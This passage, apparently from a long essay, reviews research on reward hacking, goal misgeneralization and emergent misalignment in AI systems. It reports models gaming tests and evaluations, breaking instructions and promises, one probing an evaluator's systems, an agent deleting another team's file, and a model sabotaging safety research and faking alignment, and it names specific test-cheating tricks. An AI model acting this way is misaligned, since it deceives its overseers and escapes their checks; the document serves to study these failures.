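METR then tried telling o3 not to cheat, running one task 20 times under each of several prompts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the figures. With the original prompt, o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of runs. The rate stayed at 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat" and fell to 70% when it asked the model not to reward hack. It rose to 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods the designer probably intended. A prompt explaining that the work would help scientists fight Alzheimer's disease gave 70%. The difference between 80% and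 70% is only two runs, so the individual changes are less informative than the high rate across all the prompts. METR admits, however, that the model could probably tell that the Alzheimer's story was contrived.

METR found some cases hard to classify as reward hacking. In one programming task, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, though none existed. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training. It left out another task, in which models used forbidden operations, because it could not tell whether they had learned to do this in training or had forgotten the instruction.

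### Rates in 2026

Newer models still do this. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. The analysis counts a model as cheating if it breaks a test's rules or goes outside the test's scope to reach its goal by a shortcut. An automated monitor read the records of the runs and found that every model in the analysis had tried to cheat without being prompted to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of models as five.

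In one case, AISI had misconfigured a test, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service, trying to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating runs as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR trusts neither figure, but the gap suggests how far a score can differ from the ability it is supposed to measure.

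By December, models differed widely in how often they gamed the system. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which ran agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan defines gaming broadly and includes crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

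*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, warns against pooling rates like METR's and Gray Swan's, because tests differ in what they count and in how much opportunity they give a model to cheat. Comparing the two numbers therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI nearly solved the problem within six months. The low figure does show that a powerful model need not cheat often. Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. AISI saw no clear trend, and Rogero lists studies that point in both directions.

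How often a model cheats also depends heavily on its situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

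### Confident guessing

Specification gaming can happen without break-ins or rewritten test software. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that it helps explain hallucinations, the confident false statements that are among the most common faults of chatbots. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

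Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing will earn about 30 points and produce about 70 false answers. Honestly answering "I don't know" every time would avoid the false answers but earn 0 points. Under this grading, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

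Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be to answer, and penalising wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. When t is 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − (0.7 × 9) = −6 points on average. At exactly 90% confidence, guessing and abstaining both score 0 on average.

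The mathematics is sound, but it shows only which answers score best on a test. Explaining why chatbots bluff also requires assuming that developers shape their models to do well on such tests, which is plausible because benchmark rankings help sell models. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the training reward often scores answers the same way.

Grading also cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining produces errors for statistical reasons, even when the training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because a person's name gives no clue to the date. They argue that grading explains why such guesses survive the later stages of training.

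### Testing the escape frame

The first premise of "escaped its programming" is that a program specified the right behaviour. That premise is false for the boat and the block, because their rewards specified something else. The theorem about hackable proxies suggests that this will be common, because a reward must match the designers' wishes very closely to guarantee that nothing goes wrong.

The premise is more plausible for language models, because AISI's rules and METR's prompts correctly stated in plain English what the models should not do, and the models broke these instructions. But instructions are input text, not a program, and they can have very little effect, as METR's 20-run tests show.

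The second premise is that the system behaved correctly until some moment when it departed from its programming. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rose together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. Training was doing the same thing before and after the collapse, as it did at every step for the invented boat in the earlier worked example. But to somebody watching only the true reward, a well-behaved system would seem to have suddenly escaped its programming.

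Something similar can happen within a single task. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 hard repair jobs from large public software projects. Most models began with an honest attempt. When that stalled, they searched for a copy of the official repair, first in the project's stored history and then sometimes across the whole disk. They found nothing because Gui had removed the official repairs and blocked the network. The honest work stopped at an identifiable line in the transcript, and the difference at that line was the model's input, which now included a record of failure.

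The third premise, that the departure began in the system and not in how people made it, is the hardest to test. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to a misspecified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm, and for the boat and the block this is clearly right. Still, nobody chose to have the boat circle in the lagoon. People supplied the reward, and training produced a way to earn it that they had not thought of.

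Outsiders usually cannot see how commercial language models are trained, so they have to infer what the training rewarded. METR points out that a model receives no reward during an evaluation, so cheating there is evidence of something it learned earlier. Gui thinks the models learned to search for official fixes from training exercises whose builders had forgotten to remove those fixes. This explanation fits the results well, although a general tendency to look for help would produce some of the same searches.

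More direct evidence comes from training itself. Rogero quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI models during training, including a plan to skip the real work and report success, which ends "Let's hack." Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured exploit rates from 0%, for two Claude models, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, which had an exploit rate of 0.6% on the same benchmark, according to *EvalSafetyGap*. The higher rate after reinforcement learning is consistent with the training account, but a comparison within one model family on one test cannot settle the matter.

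Vaid's results complicate this a little. The agents that saw a teammate's cheat had the same weights as those that didn't, but they cheated far more often. Training gave them the tendency to cheat, and the way the work was arranged brought it out. This still doesn't support the third premise, because people arranged the work too.

### When the model can say the shortcut is unwanted

METR raises a serious objection to the common explanation that AI systems game specifications because, like a genie, they take every wish too literally. The boat agent had no general knowledge of races, so it could not recognize that circling was wrong. A modern language model, however, can describe what its user wants, explain why cheating would be bad and state that it would never cheat. When o3 describes its plan as going against the user's intention ten times out of ten, it makes little sense to say that it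 misunderstood the request.

The objection is correct and the genie comparison should go, but the training account doesn't depend on it. A reward for passing a test makes whatever passed the test more likely, whether or not the model could explain why the user would object. Training can improve a model's answers about what the user wants without changing the programs it writes. METR suspects that its tests are more like the exercises in which developers train models to get high scores than the conversations in which they train them to follow instructions. A model that knows what the user wanted and does something else may still be doing what it was trained to do.

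How much the models know at the moment they cheat is less clear. METR questioned o3 after it had written its plan, so its answer is weak evidence about what produced the plan. AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning and, when asked about it later, called it wrong less than half the time. But AISI also saw cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which is hard to describe as any kind of misunderstanding.

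A model with this sort of knowledge is more worrying than the boat because it may be able to hide what it does. Learning to cheat can also lead to broader misbehaviour. The knowledge also complicates the claim that the system "only did what it was trained to do". Developers trained o3 to follow instructions as well as to score highly, so when it ignored a request not to cheat, it followed one part of its training and went against another. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave o3 beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then made the two conflict. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

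## Goal misgeneralization: a rewarded habit carried into the wrong setting

A better reward would have kept the CoastRunners boat out of the lagoon, but an AI system can also go wrong when its designers chose the right reward. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that earns full reward in training, then competently pursues it in a new setting where that goal is wrong.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They say an agent misgeneralizes if, once its surroundings change, it still acts capably but earns little of the reward it was trained on because it seems to be maximising a different one. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by a team at DeepMind, extends the idea to any learning system and adds the condition that the system could still do the intended task in the new setting,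 perhaps after a little tuning.

The circling boat scored very well on the reward OpenAI had given it, which made it a case of specification gaming. An agent that misgeneralizes keeps its skills but scores badly on its own training reward in a new setting. Agents can also fail by losing their skills. When the DeepMind researchers turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. A broken agent like that usually earns a reward near zero, whereas an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can score far below zero.

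### Two goals that earn the same reward

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any. The researchers wanted the agent to get the coin, so the reward matched their goal. In the training levels, however, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

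The table compares two policies that would both do perfectly in those levels. It assumes that both always survive the obstacles. An agent that just goes right will sometimes hit a randomly placed coin by accident. The table puts the chance of this at 55.5%, the rate Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured in *CoinRun* for a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right.

| Policy | Training: coin always at the right | Test: coin anywhere | Training with the coin moved in 2% of levels |
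|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go to the right-hand end | 10 | 5.55 | 9.91 |

In ordinary training, the two policies earn the same reward. The rule used earlier for the boat adjusts each policy's score according to how far its reward is from the mean. Here both rewards and their mean are 10, so neither score changes, however long training runs. The designers meant the coin, but the calculation doesn't include that information, so the reward alone doesn't determine which goal the system learns.

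*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that if the training environments do not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce a system that pursues the different goal in other environments. This outcome is possible rather than certain because the reward does not determine which of the two goals the system learns, so something else must.

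Langosco and colleagues expect that a network will tend to learn whichever goal is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features or because progress towards it comes more often. "Keep going right" is probably easier for a network to learn than "find the small round object".

A small head start can then grow. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that when several policies tie for the highest reward and others do worse, training increases the lead of whichever top policy was more common at the start. Suppose a beginner goes right on 30% of attempts and seeks the coin on 10%, earning the full reward of 10 either way, and blunders about earning nothing on the other 60%. The mean reward is 4. With a step size of 1, the score for going right rises by 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8, and the score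 for seeking the coin rises by 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6. After one step, the odds of going right rather than seeking the coin rise from 3:1 to about 10:1.

### What happened when the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

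Armstrong and colleagues, two of them at the company Aligned AI, repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.5% for the program that could only go right, and the difference may just reflect better dodging. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. When the DeepMind team made the coin invisible in its own version, the agent's reward hardly changed.

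The failure was surprisingly easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and randomizing more levels helped further. The DeepMind team found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could cope with coins placed anywhere.

The last column of the table suggests why so little variation has such a large effect. Moving the coin in 2% of levels lowers the go-right policy's average score by only 0.09 of a point, but the difference always favours coin-seeking. Starting from even odds, the boat rule would need about 75 steps to make coin-seeking 90% likely, far fewer than the 200 million steps of training. This is only an illustration, because a real network doesn't choose between two labelled policies.

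Armstrong and colleagues supplied the missing information more directly. Their proprietary method produced two guesses at the true reward, and a person chose between them by looking at pictures. After that single choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

None of this helps unless someone thinks to vary the right thing. The original 100,000 levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but not in the coin's position. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a wider area around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that training for the best average reward on a fixed set of situations can produce this kind of failure. It proposes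 concentrating training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. This looks promising, but current versions do not prevent the failure in every case.

### A bad guide and a needless question

The coin experiment was designed to produce a failure, but the most striking example in *Goal Misgeneralization* came from an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent moved around a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order often accompanied it, sometimes disappearing partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route.

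The DeepMind team then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its latest reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. Training had never rewarded following itself, though a separate part of it did make the agent predict where the partner was, which may have strengthened the habit. In a summary of the work, Google DeepMind (2022) described the goal the agent pursued as "follow the red agent".

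The same team found a milder case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten worked examples in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns, such as *j* and *o*, and then evaluated an expression. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it responded "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the variables were known. The examples were only text in a prompt, and nobody adjusted any weights, so this is "training" only in a loose sense. But all ten examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask something first", and the model's behaviour matched the second rule.

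These experiments show that goal misgeneralization happens, but as the DeepMind team acknowledges, they provide little evidence about how often, because the researchers designed many of them to produce it.

Failures in commercial products are harder to diagnose. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had learned to be informative from innocent questions and carried the habit over to harmful ones. But during training, OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. If the raters preferred the shoplifting advice, the training signal was at fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* does not settle which explanation is right.

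The goblin mentions in OpenAI's models are also a mixed case. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never launched with the "Nerdy" personality, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where training had rewarded it. But the reward was also wrong, because nobody had wanted it to favour goblins.

### The coin experiment for language models

The same ambiguity appears in models that can explain their answers. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A the correct one. A model could earn full reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A, and either way it was rewarded only for correct answers.

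They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly what guessing would give. The same model got about 67% right when it was trained on shuffled options instead. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, but accuracy fell from 82% to 31% for Llama 3.1-8B, which is bigger than several of the Qwen models.

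Unlike the coin agent, these models write out their working, so we can see that they kept the skill. They often worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, an AI judge found this in about 66% of answers, but a simple check of the last number in the working found it in 19%.

The habit also affected questions unrelated to mathematics. Mishra and colleagues gave the models a choice between a harmful act and honest work, and sampled the answer 50 times. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful act 84% of the time when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Someone who saw only the first version might have concluded that training on mathematics had corrupted the model's values. This was a single prompt, but swapping the options makes it quite clear that the model was favoring option A.

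When two goals would earn the same reward, earlier training sometimes determines which one a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed its cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

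Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how firmly this kind of preparation holds. Their models chose crews for trading ships. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit models chose profit 92% of the time.

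That result is encouraging, but it was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter models then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit models chose profit 46% of the time. A 2% change had fixed the coin agent's behaviour, but here it undid what the designers had wanted. The altered charter model still endorsed the charter about as much as before when asked about it in conversation, so a developer who relied on asking the model about its priorities would have missed the change.

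Barzdukas and colleagues built the starkest and most artificial of these cases. They taught a small model to answer either as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses questions labelled B, or as "Bob", who does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice. The researchers planted this split themselves, so the result is evidence that reward can select a hidden habit of this kind, but not that ordinary models contain one.

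### Did the system do "exactly what training rewarded"?

The coin agent and the agent that followed the bad guide both did what had earned reward under conditions that no longer held. Running past the coin earns 0 by the designers' own reward, and the other agent was penalised repeatedly for following the bad guide. People who reject the escape frame often say that a system did exactly what training rewarded, but for the coin agent this is true only in the training levels. An engineer who took that slogan literally would search the reward code for a mistake that isn't there.

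The phrase "escaped its programming" fits goal misgeneralization better than it fits specification gaming. It implies that a program specified the right behaviour, and CoinRun had something close to that in the code that gave a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. It also implies that the system behaved correctly until some moment of departure, which matches what a spectator would see.

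The agent never ran the reward code, which only graded its attempts in training. In the test it ran on its trained weights, which did not change when the coin moved, just as the payroll program did not change between 28 and 29 February. The agent with the bad guide still received its reward as an input, but its training partners had always led it the right way, so it had presumably had little chance to learn to stop following when it was penalized.

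The third premise, that the departure began in the system, is partly right. People chose where to put the coin, but they didn't intend the agent to learn to move in a particular direction instead of towards the coin. It learned this because the network and the training algorithm make some patterns easier to learn than others.

### Where is the goal?

*Goal Misgeneralization* uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had aims. On this view, a system has a goal in a given setting if we can see its behaviour there as doing some task well. Saying that the agent "learned the goal of going right" therefore describes its behaviour, and doesn't imply that it has a desire or an inner representation of the goal. Several goals can fit the same behaviour.

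Describing an agent as having a goal is more than a figure of speech, because the description can turn out to be wrong. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply to the right, so they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The other answer is that a goal is a fact about the system's internals, and behaviour is only evidence for it. On this view, the coin agent seems to have had at least two goals, neither of which was the coin. The agent has an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is to come. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them, but the actor went through the wall.

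Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the internal activity of a language model as it navigated a grid to a goal square. They trained probes, which are small models that read information out of a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, including the location of the goal square, and several of the moves the model was planning. The model's actions were broadly consistent with what the probes found. This is good evidence that a model's internal activity can contain detectable information about its goal and plans, but the prompt had given this model its goal. Finding a goal that nobody knows a model has acquired is much harder.

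In some of the same study's grids, the researchers left a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route were towards the key. It is hard to tell from the moves alone whether the model had a goal of collecting keys or was just distracted. With animals, we can usually interpret behaviour in terms of feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we have no such list for language models, which leaves any claim about their goals "very underdetermined".

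The observer's description is enough for the coin agent, because it predicts where the agent will go and the agent cannot mislead us. It is not enough for a hypothetical case that *Goal Misgeneralization* describes, in which one model does the task as intended and another behaves identically only because it knows that people would otherwise shut it down. During training, the observer would have to describe both the same way. Any real difference between them would have to be internal, and no record of good behaviour in training could reveal it.

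## Behaviour that training produced without rewarding it

The claim that an AI system "only did what it was trained to do" can mean three things. It can mean that training caused the behaviour, which is almost always true, or that training rewarded the behaviour, which is sometimes true. It can also mean that the system is trying to get reward, and nobody yet knows how often that is true.

### "Training caused it"

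Training helps cause nearly everything a model does, apart from mishaps in the surrounding software, because the model's outputs depend on its weights. This is true of correct translations as well as sabotage, so saying that training helped cause a failure is of little use to an engineer who wants to know what to change.

Training involves more than rewards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that what people write about AI can make a model behave better or worse if it is included in the pretraining data. This effect begins in pretraining, which involves no reward, and the later stages of training weaken it without removing it.

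### "Training rewarded it"

The boat in the lagoon fits this description, but whether other cases do depends on how you describe the behaviour. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that spread through a model during reinforcement learning even though the reward isn't based on them. They describe this "hitchhiking" with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection.

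For a trait that is visible in the answers themselves, the equation is short. Let s be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. Then

change in how common the trait is = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is the average of ω × s minus the product of the averages of ω and s. It is positive whenever answers with the trait gain probability overall, whatever the reason.

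A hypothetical model answers multiple-choice sums, each with a hint from the user. Training rewards only right answers, and each round multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.5.

| Kind of answer | Before | Multiplied by | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the hint, right | 30% | 1.5 | 45% |
| Agrees with the hint, wrong | 10% | 0.67 | 6.7% |
| Ignores the hint, right | 10% | 1.5 | 15% |
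| Ignores the hint, wrong | 50% | 0.67 | 33.3% |

Agreement with the hint rises from 40% to 51.7%. The formula gives the same 11.7-point increase, because the average of ω × s is 0.517, the average of ω is 1 and the average of s is 0.4. If the hints were usually bad, so that 10% of answers agreed and were right while 30% agreed and were wrong, agreement would fall from 40% to 35%, with the same reward and the same overall share of right answers.

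Some of the extra agreement in the table is harmless, because a model that gets more sums right will agree with more of the good hints. Soubki and colleagues therefore measured the effect of wrong hints alone. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. They then gave each of 512 arithmetic questions two different wrong hints, and checked how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

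Whether training rewarded sycophancy depends on how the behaviour is described. Training rewarded following good hints and gave nothing for following bad ones, so one can say that it rewarded "following hints" but not "giving wrong answers to agree with the user".

In a more artificial experiment, Soubki and colleagues built a trait that tended to appear in good answers but earned no reward itself, and it spread. When they made it appear mostly in bad answers, it declined. This is a clearer case of hitchhiking than their opening illustration, the half-metre tail of the male widowbird. In the field study they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails had more success in mating, which suggests that the tail itself was rewarded.

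### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues against the idea that these systems are after reward. In many set-ups the system never receives its reward as an input, so the word "reward" misleadingly suggests a treat that an animal wants.

Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. While the robot does this, the activity in its network is presumably about trash and trash cans. Pressing the button strengthens whatever computations led to the act, such as one that makes the arm reach out when something like trash comes into view. None of those computations has to represent the button. The robot could become excellent at earning button presses and still, in any setting we tried, seem to be trying to tidy up.

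So the fact that training selected a system for high reward does not show that the system wants high reward. A system might still come to aim at reward, though. If a model reasons about what the grader will check, and this helps it score, training will strengthen that reasoning as readily as it strengthened reaching for trash. The robot had little opportunity to reason about buttons, but a language model can draw on pretraining data that contains a great deal about how people train language models.

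*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when this would happen. Its hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps with nearly all tasks, while a trick for one kind of task helps only with that kind. In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough.

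Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to quantify such arguments. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. This is uncomfortable because varying the training levels fixed the coin agent, whose "go right" strategy fails as soon as the coin moves. A strategy of doing what the grader rewards would still earn full reward however much the tasks vary.

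### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever its grader rewards will look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader internally and adapts its behaviour to its beliefs about what will score well. Changing those beliefs should therefore change a reward-seeking model's behaviour.

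Researchers trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides that presented a false claim as fact. They did not put the claim in the prompt because a capable model may recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5 did, and it wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

The researchers first tried describing the preferences of only one party, which did not work. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law requiring a certain coding style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must endorse EU law. The researchers then used opposed pairs, in which one copy of a model learns that the grader rewards style A and that users prefer style B, and another copy learns the reverse. They measure how much more often the first copy uses style A than the second does. The difference is positive if the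 model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the users.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favoured the grader more, whether it was set against the users, the leadership or EU law. Results for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

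Coding style is trivial, but another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | After documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
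|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it trained on any of these documents, so nearly all of the change came from the other condition. After training on documents that described a grader that rewarded honesty, the model usually kept its promise, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, gave similar results.

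Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that outside researchers had trained to reward hack. On one coding habit, the reward-hacking version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

These versions of o3 were unfinished, not the version OpenAI released. Two of the four main coding tests showed smaller increases and gave mixed evidence. The method also cannot distinguish a model that treats approval as an end in itself from one that goes along with its grader to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several possible motivations of this kind and has no special status among them. For instance, a model might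 seek the return on a single action rather than the reward for the whole episode.

In the one failed replication so far, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably much lighter than o3's, so both results could easily be right. For now, Turner seems to have been right that training on rewards does not automatically produce reward-seeking, but at least one large model does seem to have developed it.

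### Insecure code and bad advice

A model that follows bad hints is doing something close to what earned it reward, but sometimes a model's behaviour is much less closely related to its training.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with some code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Emergent misalignment has since become the name for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

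The most informative comparison kept the same insecure code, but the users asked for it to be insecure and gave a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what the conversation implied about the assistant that wrote it.

### Cheating that led to sabotage

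In that case, the model imitated examples that researchers had made bad on purpose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examined something closer to ordinary practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model some knowledge of how to cheat on coding tests, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, and chose tasks they knew were open to these cheats. One cheat made every comparison come out as equal, another ended the program before the tests had checked anything, and the third altered the test report.

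The model learned to cheat, which is ordinary reward hacking. At the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of misalignment unrelated to passing coding exercises. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be better aligned than it was. Nobody had rewarded the sabotage or the pretence. Standard safety training on chat conversations later made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

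As one remedy, Anthropic's researchers added a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable in this setting, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, and cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The reward code and the available cheats stayed the same, but as with the computer security class, the context no longer made the act a bad one.

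The usual explanation, which a team at AISI suggests as a rough picture, is that a model which learns to do bad things takes on the character of "a bad model". If the prompt permits the cheating, it is no longer a bad thing to do, so the model has nothing bad to generalise from. This explanation fits both experiments well, although neither involved examining the network's internals to check it.

### Repeating Anthropic's study on open models

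Anthropic does not publish its training set-up, so the AISI team rebuilt the experiment with open models and software. Golechha, Black and Bloom published the results in March 2026 in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters.

The cheating replicated fairly well. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. When the models knew about the cheats only from invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

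Misalignment was much less consistent. One of the worst models, a version of Olmo 7B, misbehaved in 65% of runs on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. The AISI team also switched to a stricter judge, which does not count gibberish or confusion as misalignment, so their percentages are hard to compare with Anthropic's.

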